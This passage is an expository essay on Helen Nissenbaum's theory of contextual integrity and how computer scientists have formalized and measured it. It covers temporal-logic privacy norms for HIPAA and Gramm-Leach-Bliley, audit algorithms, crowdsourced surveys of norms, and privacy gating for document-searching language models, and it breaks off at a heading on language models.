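# Formalizing and measuring contextual integrity: Helen Nissenbaum's work with computer scientists

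## What contextual integrity says and which parts suit a computer

Contextual integrity (CI) is the theory that people have privacy as long as information about them flows in line with the norms of the social setting it belongs to. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, now at Cornell Tech, set it out in a 2004 law review article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. She built on Michael Walzer's "spheres of justice", the idea that different areas of social life should distribute their goods by different rules. She focused on public surveillance, which older accounts of privacy handled badly because people in public have hidden nothing but may still object to being recorded.

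Computer scientists took an interest in contextual integrity partly because Nissenbaum describes privacy norms in a form much like a database record. That part of the theory is fairly easy to put into software, but the part that explains why anyone should obey the norms has mostly been left out.

### Contexts, norms and the five parameters

A context is a recognized area of social life, such as healthcare, education, politics or the family. Each has its own roles, activities and norms, which serve its purposes. In a short overview, *Privacy in Context* (2007), Nissenbaum imagined a visitor from space who reports home on a hospital, listing who does what but leaving out that the hospital exists to heal people. The audience could make no sense of the report. She later decided that she had stressed purposes too little. Nissenbaum (2019) wrote in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food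 Chain* that purposes and values define the essence of a context and are also what people argue about most. Almost everyone wants healthcare to cure disease, for example, but people disagree over whether prevention matters more than cure. One place can contain several contexts, so a nurse buying lunch in the hospital canteen is acting as a customer.

An informational norm is a rule about which flows of personal information are appropriate in a context. Some norms are statutes or professional codes. Many are habits that nobody has written down, such as not asking colleagues what they earn. A complete statement of a norm gives a value to each of five parameters:

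- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the subject, whom it is about
- the information type, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary
- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient

Sender, recipient and subject are roles, so if a doctor is also the patient's cousin, different norms apply when the doctor hears the same news at the clinic and at a family dinner. The transmission principle, the least familiar item on the list, is the condition under which information flows. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, likened it to a sluicegate. For example, a credit bureau sends a mortgage applicant's credit report to the bank on condition that the applicant has signed a waiver. Consent, notice, confidentiality, a court's warrant, payment and reciprocity can also be transmission principles.

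Suppose a patient tells a doctor about chest pains. This flow of information fits the healthcare norm, which is roughly that patients report symptoms in confidence to the people treating them, who share the reports with nobody outside the treatment. If the clinic's online form instead delivers the same message to the patient's employer, only one value, the recipient, has changed, but the flow breaks the norm even if the employer never tells anyone. Now suppose the message goes to the doctor again, but the clinic's terms allow the doctor to sell whatever patients report. The doctor learns the same thing as in the first case, but the flow breaks the norm because the condition attached to it has changed, even before anyone sells anything.

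| Sender | Recipient | Subject | Information type | Transmission principle | Fits the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Doctor | Patient | Symptom | In confidence | Yes |
| Patient | Employer | Patient | Symptom | In confidence | No |
| Patient | Doctor | Patient | Symptom | Recipient may sell it | No |

Nissenbaum insists on values for all five parameters. She and Kirsten Martin ran two large surveys in which respondents judged short descriptions of information flows. She reads the results as support for her view that a description that omits a parameter is ambiguous, so different people may interpret it differently. She does allow leaving a value unstated when the setting fixes it. For example, hospital software can usually assume that the subject is a patient.

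Whether five parameters are enough is less settled. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked with Nissenbaum on formalizing the theory, has argued for a sixth, how the recipient uses the information, because American privacy rules for health and finance often depend on it. By 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded". Malkin (2023), an introduction to the theory for security and privacy workers, shows how roles can stand in for use. A company that takes voice recordings to answer questions acts as an information provider. If it mines the same recordings for advertising, it acts as an advertiser, a role the norm does not cover. This approach works only if whoever writes the norm defines the roles finely enough.

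### Secrecy and control

Two older ideas of privacy would judge the patient's case differently. One treats privacy as secrecy, so the patient gave some up by speaking to the doctor. Nissenbaum thinks this idea does privacy a disservice because it makes every useful flow of information look like a sacrifice. In her view, people who report their earnings to the tax authority or their finances to a landlord give up no privacy, because those flows are appropriate.

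The other idea is control. The legal scholar Charles Fried defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves", which Shmatikov quotes in the lecture course *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. On this view, a ticked consent box could make the doctor's sale of symptoms acceptable. For Nissenbaum, the subject's control is one transmission principle among many, and it can't determine whether a flow is acceptable until someone specifies the other four parameters. She points to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. People were angry about who had ended up with the data, as well as about the failure to ask the users.

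One critic of the break with secrecy is Sophia Wushanley. In a talk that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider (2026) summarize in *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report*, she observed that privacy disputes are very often about whether to stop a flow. Her example was a doctor deciding whether to report a patient's infection to the health authorities or to people who may have caught the disease. Wushanley would accept that privacy often works as a constraint on sharing, and would treat it as one of several goods that a society pursues. On her view, the patient loses some privacy for a good reason when the doctor reports the infection, whereas on Nissenbaum's view the patient loses none if the report is appropriate. The two views may well recommend the same action, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call the patient's loss.

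### Comparing a flow with the norms

The theory has a descriptive part, which covers what the norms are and whether a given flow of information fits them, and a normative part, which covers whether the norms deserve to be followed.

*Privacy in Context*, an online glossary by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, lays out the descriptive half as a procedure. The analyst identifies the context, describes the flow by its five parameters, finds the norms that govern such flows, and compares the flow with them. If the flow conforms to the norms, the analysis ends. If it breaches a norm, or if no norm applies, which the glossary calls a lacuna, the analyst goes on to the normative half.

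Nissenbaum compared the flows of information before and after electronic road tolls to answer defenders who said that the tolls posed no new threat, because drivers are out in public for all to see. Drivers were as visible as before, but the recipients, the information types and the terms had all changed. A toll collector taking cash did not know who the driver was and would soon forget the car. A radio tag sends an identity number to a central database, which links it to credit card details and earlier trips, keeps it permanently, and makes it available to many people besides the collector.

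Nissenbaum notes that explicit norms probably cover only a fraction of the information flows in daily life. Courts, stock exchanges and hospitals have many rules about information, while shopping malls and beauty parlors have few. Many new technologies break no explicit norm because the flows they create were not possible before.

A breach is only a prima facie violation. It is grounds for suspicion, which further argument may remove. Nissenbaum gives two reasons for this: a theory that treated every departure from custom as wrong would rule out new flows, which can be highly beneficial, and it would give no grounds for criticizing custom. In her lecture slides *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2025), she first defines CI, as an approximation, as requiring flows to conform to entrenched norms, then changes this to legitimate norms in the final version.

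### Testing whether a norm is legitimate

The test of legitimacy has three layers. If the employer in the earlier example defends the practice of receiving a patient's symptom, an analyst first looks at the interests of everyone affected. The patient could lose a job or a promotion, and the employer could gain healthier staff. The analyst then considers ethical and political values, such as fairness, autonomy and freedom of speech, to help judge whether it is just for the employer to hold that power over the patient.

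Many privacy debates only weigh one side's interests and values against the other's. Nissenbaum also considers the purposes of the context. Patients who fear that others will learn about their symptoms may lie to their doctors, switch from one doctor to another, or avoid care. Their health then suffers, and other people's may too, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. This is a reason to keep the old norm regardless of whose interests count for more.

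The same layer can also justify sharing information against the patient's wishes. If a disease is spreading, healthcare's purposes may support a report to public health officials. Purposes can also explain why the same kind of information follows opposite norms in related settings. Citizens vote in secret, which protects them from intimidation and gives each an equal voice. Their representatives vote openly, and although they may face some of the same pressures, Nissenbaum argues that accountability matters more in their case.

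Nissenbaum gives entrenched norms the benefit of the doubt because she presumes that they reflect a settled compromise among many interests. She anticipates the objection that practices become entrenched because they suit the powerful, and answers that her test is as likely as any to expose such cases. That answer is weaker if people follow the glossary's procedure to the letter. For example, Malkin mentions the norm in many workplaces that employees do not tell each other their salaries, which may weaken their bargaining power and hurt underrepresented minorities. An employee who keeps quiet conforms to the norm, so the procedure ends before anyone has examined the norm itself. Nissenbaum offers a way around this problem in her 2019 article, where she says that an analyst can test a practice directly, without first comparing it with a rival.

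Prégent (2025) raises a different objection in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, arguing that the theory cannot assess technologies that severely disrupt established practices and norms. This is a real problem for the descriptive half, which needs stable norms for comparison. An analyst can still apply the three layers without stable norms, but loses the presumption that usually decides close cases.

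### What a program can take over

Comparing a flow with a norm mostly means matching values, which computers do well. If both are written with the same five parameters, a program can compare them and report a match, a mismatch or the absence of any rule. In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues use contextual integrity to determine which practices are appropriate and why others cause indignation, and focus their own work on representing and enforcing the resulting policies in information systems.

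Even this half has parts that are hard to automate. A hospital's records can show who held which role and which of two events came first, but not, for certain, whether a disclosure was for treatment or whether a doctor really suspected a crime. Datta and colleagues leave such conditions to human auditors. Information types are also difficult, because they belong to the vocabulary of a context ("symptom", "grade"), while a device records mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates. Nissenbaum concedes that such raw data have no evident meaning, so the norms don't apply to them at all until somebody infers something from them.

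The normative half is much further from being computable. It has no common scale for weighing a patient's embarrassment against an outbreak, and people dispute even the purposes of the context. Malkin grants that these judgments are subjective and that the theory cannot decide every case definitively. Software that implements only the descriptive half can therefore report that somebody broke a rule, but calling that a privacy violation also requires the test of legitimacy. *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) draws this distinction.

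Nissenbaum's collaborations with computer scientists have followed this division. In 2006 she, Adam Barth, Anupam Datta and John Mitchell published *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, which expresses informational norms in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. According to the abstract, the paper formalizes only "some aspects" of the theory. Formalizing the theory also changed it slightly. Nissenbaum had earlier separated norms about the type of information from norms about its transmission, but she reported in 2007 that attempts at formalization had shown both to be parameters of a single kind of norm.

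Ten years later, Nissenbaum wrote *Learning Privacy Expectations by Crowdsourcing Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) with Yan Shvartzshnaider, Schrasing Tong and four others at New York University and Princeton. They asked paid online workers about information flows. In 2017, she, Sebastian Benthall and Seda Gürses surveyed how computer scientists had used the theory. Benthall (2018) reprinted the survey in *Context, Causality, and Information Flow*.

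Someone building a system that respects informational norms has to find out what the norms are and state them precisely enough for a machine to check a flow against them. The 2006 logic addresses how to state them. Earlier formal work had mostly taken the norms from legislation and regulation, but, as Yan Shvartzshnaider pointed out in a blog post about the 2016 study, laws lag behind practice. The main American statute on student records dates from 1974, decades before any school used Facebook or Google in its teaching.

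## Writing privacy norms in temporal logic

Laws are a convenient place to start because their norms are already written down, though they may lag behind practice. Barth and colleagues worked with clauses from three American statutes: HIPAA (health records), COPPA (children's data online), and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (financial institutions). Many of these clauses depend on the order of events. A hospital may need a patient's permission before it releases a record, and a bank may have to notify a customer after a disclosure. Temporal logic can express such conditions directly.

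### Agents, messages and traces

The model is a simplified world in which agents send each other messages about agents. In the usual example, Alice sends Charlie's Social Security number to Bob. The content of a message is a set of pairs, each made up of an agent and an attribute, which is a type of information. Alice's message contains the pair (Charlie, Social Security number). The model leaves out the digits and tracks only who knows which attribute of whom.

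It does this with a set of triples called the knowledge state. The triple (Bob, Charlie, Social Security number) means that Bob knows Charlie's number. When Bob receives a message m, the knowledge state κ grows. In the notation of Peter Radics's 2009 course slides on the paper:

```
κ′ = κ ∪ ({Bob} × content(m))
```

Computation rules then add whatever Bob can work out. For example, a rule might be that anyone who knows a person's date of birth also knows the person's age. Nobody in this model forgets anything, so it cannot represent the toll collector who soon forgets a car.

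Agents hold roles, which can change over time. Every role belongs to exactly one context. For example, "doctor" and "patient" might belong to healthcare and "teller" to banking. A trace is a sequence of steps, each of which records what each agent knows, which roles each agent holds and what action comes next. A trace can represent a real log or a possible future.

Formulas describe what is true at a given step of a trace. The basic ones are send(p1, p2, m), meaning p1 sends p2 the message m; contains(m, q, t), meaning m contains attribute t about q; and inrole(p, r), meaning p is active in role r. Temporal operators let a formula refer to other steps. In the formulas below, □ means "at every step", ◇ means "now or at some later step" and ◆ means "now or at some earlier step". The operator "since" can express consent that people can withdraw, such as when a customer agreed at some point and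 has not objected since.

### Positive and negative norms

A positive norm permits a flow if a condition holds, and a negative norm permits it only if a condition holds. Both contain the five parameters. In outline, with ψ for the transmission principle, they look like this:

```
positive:  inrole(p1, r1) ∧ inrole(p2, r2) ∧ inrole(q, r3) ∧ (t ∈ T) ∧ ψ
negative:  inrole(p1, r1) ∧ inrole(p2, r2) ∧ inrole(q, r3) ∧ (t ∈ T) → ψ
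```

Positive and negative norms differ only in their last connective, which is "and" in a positive norm and "implies" in a negative one. If the roles or the information type do not match, the positive norm is false and so does not permit the message, while the negative norm is true and so does not forbid it.

A policy combines the norms into one formula, with φ⁺ for positive norms and φ⁻ for negative ones:

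```
□ for all p1, p2, q, m, t:
    send(p1, p2, m) ∧ contains(m, q, t)
      → (φ⁺1 ∨ … ∨ φ⁺n) ∧ (φ⁻1 ∧ … ∧ φ⁻k)
```

Whenever somebody sends personal information, at least one positive norm must permit the flow, and the flow must satisfy every negative norm that applies.

Mitchell (2008), in *Medical Privacy and Business Process Design*, gave an example from HIPAA. Patients can see the health information a hospital holds about them, except for psychotherapy notes, which require a psychiatrist's approval. The general rule becomes a positive norm and the exception a negative one. If a patient asks for a blood test result, the positive norm permits the flow and the negative norm does not apply. If the patient asks for psychotherapy notes, the positive norm still permits the flow, since the notes are a kind of health information, but the negative norm blocks it unless the trace contains an earlier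 message of approval from a psychiatrist.

Prohibitions therefore override permissions. Barth and colleagues conjectured that privacy statutes work this way, and *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) confirmed it by formalizing both laws at length. The formula also forbids any flow that no positive norm covers. Nissenbaum's own procedure submits such a flow to moral analysis, so the logic is stricter than her theory about new flows.

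### The Gramm-Leach-Bliley clause

The paper's best-known example is a rule that a financial institution must notify a consumer, before or after sharing the consumer's non-public personal information with a company outside its corporate group. Datta (2018), in *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, recalled that the rule splits neatly into the five parameters. The institution is the sender, the outside company is the recipient, and the consumer is the subject. The information type is non-public personal information, and the transmission principle is the duty to notify.

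The following version is a reconstruction from the predicates above, with "npi" for non-public personal information:

```
inrole(p1, institution) ∧ inrole(p2, non-affiliate)
  ∧ inrole(q, consumer) ∧ (t ∈ npi)
  → ◆ send(p1, q, notice) ∨ ◇ send(p1, q, notice)
```

Suppose a bank passes a customer's account balance to a marketing firm in March. A notice sent in January makes the part with ◆ true, a notice sent in June makes the part with ◇ true, and either one satisfies the norm. Because this is a negative norm, the bank still needs a positive norm that permits the sharing.

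The formula has no deadline, which makes it hard to enforce. A bank that has sent no notice by December has not yet broken the norm, because it could still send one the following year. No finite log can therefore prove a violation. The formula also sets no limit on a notice's age, so one from decades ago would cover every later disclosure.

### Checking policies and actions

Once a policy is written as a formula, several practical questions become standard problems in logic. A policy is consistent if some trace satisfies it, meaning that agents could in principle obey it. One policy entails another if every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. A hospital could use entailment to check whether its own rules are strict enough for HIPAA. It could combine two policies by joining their formulas with "and".

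Entailment only tests whether a policy is strict enough. A hospital policy that forbade all messages would pass this test for any law whose norms only restrict messages, but the hospital could not treat anyone. Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Sharada Sundaram later extended the logic to address this problem, using a patient web portal at Vanderbilt's hospital as their example. As Mitchell described it, they required that only nurses and doctors receive health questions and that patients have some strategy for getting their questions answered. The second requirement brings a context's purpose into the logic in a limited way.

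A person or program about to send a message needs to know only whether sending it is acceptable given what has already happened. The paper calls an action weakly compliant if it meets all the requirements that apply now, and strongly compliant if there is also some possible future in which everyone meets every later duty.

The check for weak compliance splits each requirement into a present part and a future part. For example, "send a notice now or at some later step" is equivalent to "send a notice now, or be under the same requirement at the next step". If the bank sends no notice today, the program carries the requirement forward, so it outputs both a verdict on the action and a list of duties still to be met.

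That list may be impossible to satisfy. In an invented example, a bank's policy contains the notice clause and a second negative norm that forbids the bank from sending personal information to any customer who has asked for no further contact. Customers cannot withdraw that request. A customer who has never received a notice makes the request on Sunday. On Monday the bank shares the customer's balance with an outside firm, as one of its positive norms permits.

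Monday's action is weakly compliant, because the notice can come later and the bank has not contacted the customer. It is not strongly compliant, because the notice clause still requires the bank to send a notice, and every notice includes the customer's name and account number, so sending one would break the no-contact norm. If the bank had sent the notice on Saturday, the same disclosure would have been strongly compliant.

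Checking strong compliance takes more computation because it requires looking ahead. Mitchell reported that a program can decide weak compliance in polynomial time, while strong compliance is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The known algorithms for the hardest problems in that class can take exponential time. Programs can also check consistency and entailment using standard procedures for temporal logic. For instance, to test whether policy A entails policy B, a program searches for a trace that satisfies A and violates B.

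These results depend on finite sets of agents, attributes and messages. With a finite set of agents, "for all agents" is shorthand for a list of statements joined by "and", one for each agent. A program can write out the list and get a formula in propositional temporal logic, which has no variables and for which decision procedures exist. This is impossible with infinite sets, and temporal logic with unrestricted variables is undecidable in general. Even a finite list can be very long, since a norm with variables for sender, recipient and subject has a million combinations for 100 agents, not counting attributes and messages.

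### Comparison with access control and privacy languages

Computer systems already had ways to express rules about data. The most familiar, role-based access control (RBAC), assigns permissions to roles and roles to users. In its basic version, rules can't depend on whom the information is about, so a hospital that lets doctors open patient charts lets any doctor open any patient's chart. XACML, a general language for access rules, is more flexible. Its rules can refer to almost any property of the user, the data or the setting, and can attach obligations to a decision. However, the language has no way to check whether anyone can fulfil those obligations.

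Two other languages, P3P and EPAL, dealt specifically with privacy. Websites used P3P to publish their privacy policies in a form that browsers could read. It describes what a site does with its visitors' data, so it is of little use when a doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. Companies could use IBM's EPAL for their internal rules, but according to Datta and colleagues, it lacks built-in obligations and temporal operators.

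Barth and colleagues claimed an advantage for their norms, which cover whom the information is about, how it travels, and what the subject and the users of the information did before or must do afterwards. The advantage is real for laws such as Gramm-Leach-Bliley, but applying a temporal norm requires a reliable history of who sent what to whom. An ordinary access rule requires only the current request and a table of permissions.

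### From sample clauses to whole laws

The 2006 paper formalized only sample clauses, and the rest of a law can change a clause's practical effect. Another section of Gramm-Leach-Bliley requires a bank to give consumers a chance to opt out before it first discloses their information to an outside company. A disclosure has to satisfy both clauses, so a bank has less freedom to notify consumers afterwards than the single formula would allow.

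DeYoung and colleagues gave what they believed were the first complete formalizations of the parts of HIPAA and Gramm-Leach-Bliley that deal with transmitting information. The formalizations ran to about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations. The researchers left out sections that impose only general requirements, such as one requiring organizations to develop standards for keeping records secure. They kept the structure of positive and negative norms but needed a richer logic, which they called PrivacyLFP.

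One addition handles real time, so that a formula can require a privacy notice every 365 days instead of just "eventually". Another handles clauses that refer to themselves. Under Gramm-Leach-Bliley, for example, a company that receives data from a bank may pass it to another company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly, so the definition of a lawful disclosure contains the term "lawful disclosure". PrivacyLFP handles this with fixed points, which define a term as the solution of an equation in which the term itself appears.

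The laws also refer to purposes and beliefs, which the 2006 model leaves out. One HIPAA clause lets a hospital send the police a dead patient's records if it suspects a crime, and without that condition the clause would cover every patient who dies. PrivacyLFP has symbols for both, but people still have to judge them. By a preliminary count, organizations could enforce 12 of 15 Gramm-Leach-Bliley clauses and 47 of 84 HIPAA clauses with little or no human auditing of individual transmissions.

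None of this tests whether the norms are legitimate. DeYoung and colleagues noted that calling a formula a norm does not imply that the legal clause captures an appropriate social norm. Nissenbaum later worked on the question of legitimacy with the computer scientist Michael Tschantz. In *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2023), they reported progress in understanding how a context's purpose can make its norms legitimate, but said more work was needed on how contexts form and what determines their purposes.

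### Auditing with incomplete records

In 2011 Datta and colleagues described an algorithm called "reduce", designed to work when a computer lacks some of the facts it needs, as it often will. It marks every basic statement as true, false or unknown. A statement may be unknown because it concerns the future or somebody's purpose or belief, or because the relevant database is unavailable.

They illustrated the logic with a simplified rule: a hospital may send a patient's health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient consented beforehand. Suppose the log shows that the hospital sent Alice's prescription to Bob. If a complete record of consents includes Alice's, "reduce" returns "true" and the audit ends. If she did not consent and Bob is not her doctor, it returns "false", indicating a violation. If she did not consent but Bob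 is her doctor, the result depends on the purpose, so the algorithm returns only that condition for a human auditor to check.

The remaining formula contains only statements whose truth is unknown, and "reduce" can run again when more information arrives. "Reduce" generalizes the check for weak compliance, where the remaining formula consisted of future duties. It does not test strong compliance, so it could still approve a first step that leads to a dead end like the bank's. An employee can also run "reduce" before acting by adding the planned disclosure to the log as a hypothesis.

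The algorithm no longer needs finite sets of agents and messages. Instead, policy writers restrict every "for all" or "there exists" so that only finitely many cases can matter. For example, a rule about all possible messages becomes a rule about the messages the hospital actually sent. The running time is polynomial in the size of the log. Datta and colleagues tested the program against the entire HIPAA Privacy Rule, though on simulated logs.

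The questions left over may still be more than auditors can handle. Hospital employees do look up celebrities, relatives and neighbours without a proper reason. The group therefore designed a second algorithm, which recommends how many accesses of each type to inspect within a fixed budget. It adjusts the numbers as violations come to light, and over many rounds its average losses approach those of the best fixed plan an auditor could have chosen with hindsight.

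### Use at Bing and in document retrieval

Datta's next project dealt with a large commercial system, Microsoft's search engine Bing. It used a policy language called Legalease, designed for lawyers and privacy staff, and a tool called Grok, which labels the data in a company's programs. One sample policy forbids using full IP addresses for advertising but allows using them to detect abuse, as long as nobody combines them with account information. Legalease expresses this as a rule with nested exceptions, a structure that Datta traced to the earlier work on HIPAA and Gramm-Leach-Bliley.

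Grok starts with labels from developers and automatic rules, then follows the data from one program to the next. About 200 annotations were enough to label 60% of the points in the data-flow graph. A checker compares the labelled code with the policy and reports possible violations before the code runs. Microsoft used the system on Bing's advertising pipeline. The sample policy, however, mentions only data types and purposes, with no sender, recipient or subject. Datta described the policies in use as "quite far from CI flow norms".

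Other projects also chose simpler languages. In *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016), for example, Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues encoded norms in Datalog, a logic-programming language in which every query terminates.

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) applies contextual integrity to language models that search an organization's documents. It follows Barth and colleagues in treating the norm as an input that somebody else must supply. A conventional program, the gate, sits between the model and the documents. It reads a label on each document that lists the roles that may receive it and how sensitive it is. To get a patient's chart, the person asking must have both a permitted role and an assignment to that patient, which closes the gap in basic role-based access control. The language model receives only what the gate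 releases, and the wording of a request does not affect the gate's decision.

In a test with 105 invented clinical documents and 24 invented users, the gate made the correct decision for all 2,520 combinations. This mainly confirms that the program works as designed, since the researchers wrote the labels and the policy themselves. When language models wrote the labels instead, they assigned the right sensitivity level to 78–86% of documents, but in the worst case they reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23%. When the researchers repeated the same labelling request five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, depending on the model and its settings. On 214 flows from HIPAA court cases, the best configuration was 87.8% accurate but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits.

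Thornton and colleagues conclude that accountable people should write the policy and that software outside the model should enforce it. But their gate is much less expressive than the 2006 logic. It ignores earlier requests and doesn't evaluate the transmission principle as a separate condition, so it could not enforce the Gramm-Leach-Bliley duty to notify a customer before or after a disclosure.

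## Finding the norms by asking people

In a 2016 study, Shvartzshnaider, Nissenbaum and their co-authors proposed asking the people concerned for the norms that such programs need when no statute supplies them. Their method starts with lists of roles and information types and produces rules that a program can enforce. They tried it on university education, the context they knew best.

### Turning lists into questions

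The subject of every flow was a student. The senders and recipients included professors, teaching assistants (TAs), the registrar, classmates and parents, and the information types ranged from grades to library records. The researchers used six transmission principles: the information was kept confidential, the sender had told the student, the student had given permission, the recipient had asked, the purpose was to improve learning, and the student was performing below a B-minus.

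A script inserted one value from each list into a yes-or-no question template. One possible question was whether a student's professor may share the student's grade with the student's TA on condition of confidentiality. The combinations produced about 28,000 questions. Two of the researchers removed pairs of senders and information types that made no sense, such as a librarian passing on posts from an online course, which left 1,411 questions.

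Shvartzshnaider and colleagues recruited 451 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. All were US residents aged 18 to 26 who were students or had graduated within the past three years. Each earned $2 for a survey of 88 or 89 questions, and between 28 and 32 people judged each flow. The technical report lists 15 surveys, but 15 surveys of that length can't hold all 1,411 questions. The *HCOMP Dataset* on privaci.info contains 16 surveys, which is enough.

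Besides yes and no, respondents could answer that a question did not make sense because the sender was unlikely to have the information, because the recipient would already have it, or because the wording was ambiguous.

### Choosing a threshold

The measure of consensus is the share of all respondents who said yes:

```
approval of a flow = yes answers / all answers
```

An answer of "Does not make sense" counts in the denominator, so it has the same effect as a no. Raising the threshold from 50% to 66% reduced the number of flows that passed from 315 to 115. On 36 questions, equal numbers said yes and no. According to Yan Shvartzshnaider's blog post, respondents strongly approved of a professor sending a student's attendance record to a graduate school with the student's permission, and strongly opposed a TA telling classmates the grades of a student who was doing badly.

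In their published abstract for a 2016 conference, Yan Shvartzshnaider and the other researchers claim "strong majoritarian consensus". That is generous, since at least two-thirds of respondents gave the same yes-or-no answer to only 415 questions, or 29%.

To choose between thresholds, the researchers counted how often each respondent's answers differed from the resulting rules. Total disagreement was lowest for thresholds between 40% and 60%. Siding with the majority on a question always leaves the fewest people in disagreement, so this result is no evidence that the rules capture real norms. Raising the threshold from 50% to 66% increased disagreement by 4.8%, and the people who disagreed most with the stricter rules were those who had approved of the most flows.

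### From an approved flow to a rule and a query

Each approved flow becomes a rule in Datalog. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues print a rule that lets professors tell students their own grades on request. The rule below is a reconstruction on the same pattern for the flow from professor to TA, supposing that it passes the threshold. The sign ":-" means "if", and words with a capital letter are variables:

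```
allowed(class, Sndr, Recp, Subj, grade, confidentiality) :-
    inrole(class, Sndr, professor),
    inrole(class, Recp, ta),
    inrole(class, Subj, student).
```

The system also needs facts about who holds which role:

```
inrole(class, steve, professor).
inrole(class, alice, ta).
inrole(class, bob, student).
```

Before Steve sends Alice Bob's grade, the system runs a query:

```
?- allowed(class, steve, alice, bob, grade, confidentiality).
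```

The three facts satisfy the three conditions, so the answer is true. If Steve tried to send the grade to Carol, who is only a student, no rule would match and the answer would be false. As in the 2006 logic, any flow that no rule permits is forbidden. At the 50% threshold, this default forbade 1,096 flows, although only 645 had a majority of no answers.

Confidentiality is a label in this encoding. The query checks only that Steve attached the label to the message, so nothing stops Alice from repeating the grade the next day. The 2006 logic could instead express confidentiality as a limit on Alice's later messages.

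### Checking the rules for conflicts

The researchers then used Z3, an automated theorem prover, to check whether the approved rules excluded every flow that had not passed. For each of those 1,096 flows, Z3 searched for a situation in which the approved rules would allow it. The rules belong to a fragment of logic for which this search always finishes, and any situation Z3 finds is a real conflict. Each experiment took less than five seconds on a laptop.

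Z3 found no conflicts when the researchers assumed that nobody held two roles, but it found 138 when they allowed for realistic overlaps. For instance, respondents approved of a professor sharing a student's test result with a TA but not with other students. If Alice is both a TA and a student, the rule for TAs lets the professor share the result with her, even though respondents rejected sharing it with another student.

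Nissenbaum's theory can resolve this conflict because the norm depends on the capacity in which Alice receives the result. The Datalog facts record which roles she holds but not which one she is acting in. The researchers did not try to resolve the conflicts, but they suggested refining the rules or the definitions of roles.

A second check looked for chains of permitted flows that led to a recipient whom the first sender could not tell directly. At the 66% threshold, it found 59 types of chain. In one, a TA could report a struggling student's attendance to the professor, and the professor could report it to the department chair, but only 17% of respondents would let the TA report it directly to the chair. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues treat this as a possible sign that the rules do not match what people expect. It may equally be a sensible norm, since the professor can decide whether the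 absences are worth mentioning. The sender is also one of the parameters in contextual integrity, so a direct flow need not be permitted just because each step in the chain is.

### Surveys of other contexts

Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, applied the method to household devices. They combined eight devices, eight recipients, nine information types and thirteen transmission principles, one of which was no condition. The device's owner was always the subject. Dropping implausible combinations, such as a refrigerator sending its owner's heart rate, left 3,840 flows. They surveyed 1,731 American adults on Mechanical Turk in less than six hours, for $2,800.

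Respondents generally found it unacceptable for a device to send information outside the home unless the owner had consented. For every device, they objected to information being sent to internet service providers, used for advertising or stored indefinitely. They found it much less acceptable for a fitness tracker to send recorded audio than exercise data. Manufacturers can use these results to choose default settings. The preference for consent is harder to act on because, as Apthorpe and colleagues acknowledge, existing ways of obtaining consent, such as privacy policies, have well-known faults.

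Many older polls asked people how sensitive a type of information was. Respondents asked about "health information" have to imagine who gets it and why. One may picture a doctor and another an advertiser, so their ratings mix the effect of the information type with the effects of recipient and use. To separate these effects, Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin ran surveys that varied each factor independently in vignettes, short descriptions of one information flow each. They found that the recipient and the use strongly affected people's judgments. Respondents objected to commercial use even of information that people had willingly disclosed, a finding that Diamantis quotes in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025).

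In their 2016 study, Martin and Nissenbaum used vignettes that named only an information type, the party collecting it and its use. They said they left out the other parameters to make the descriptions easier to read. According to *Position*, they also set out to measure individual preferences so they could compare their results with those of studies that did not use contextual integrity.

In 2022 Shikun Zhang, Shvartzshnaider, Nissenbaum and two colleagues used vignettes to survey 890 people about COVID-19 vaccination certificates, with a sample stratified to reflect the US population. Advertising and marketing partners were again among the least acceptable recipients. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu compare this result with their own in *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models* (2024).

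Crowdworkers can also help identify the information flows a company describes in its privacy policy. For a 2019 study, *Going Against the (Appropriate) Flow*, Shvartzshnaider, Apthorpe, Nick Feamster and Nissenbaum had 141 crowdworkers mark the five parameters in 48 excerpts from 17 companies' policies, which they did reliably. The researchers also analyzed Facebook's policy themselves and found that the version revised after the Cambridge Analytica scandal still omitted important parameters or described them vaguely. This use of crowdsourcing assumes less than the surveys do, because it relies on people only to read a text, not to decide what is acceptable.

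### Detecting leaks in email

Software must identify the information flows in ordinary messages before it can enforce norms on them. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017) describes a program that does this for email as a form of data leakage prevention (DLP). Shvartzshnaider, Nissenbaum and colleagues presented a later version in 2019. Conventional DLP tools search for patterns, such as digits arranged like a Social Security number, and ignore how the sender and recipient are related. VACCINE uses language processing to extract flows from each email, then compares them with policies that may refer to earlier messages. The researchers tested it on emails from the collapsed energy company Enron and reported that it detected leaks more precisely than existing tools. Someone still has to write its policies, so it complements the surveys.

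### Putting the vignettes to language models

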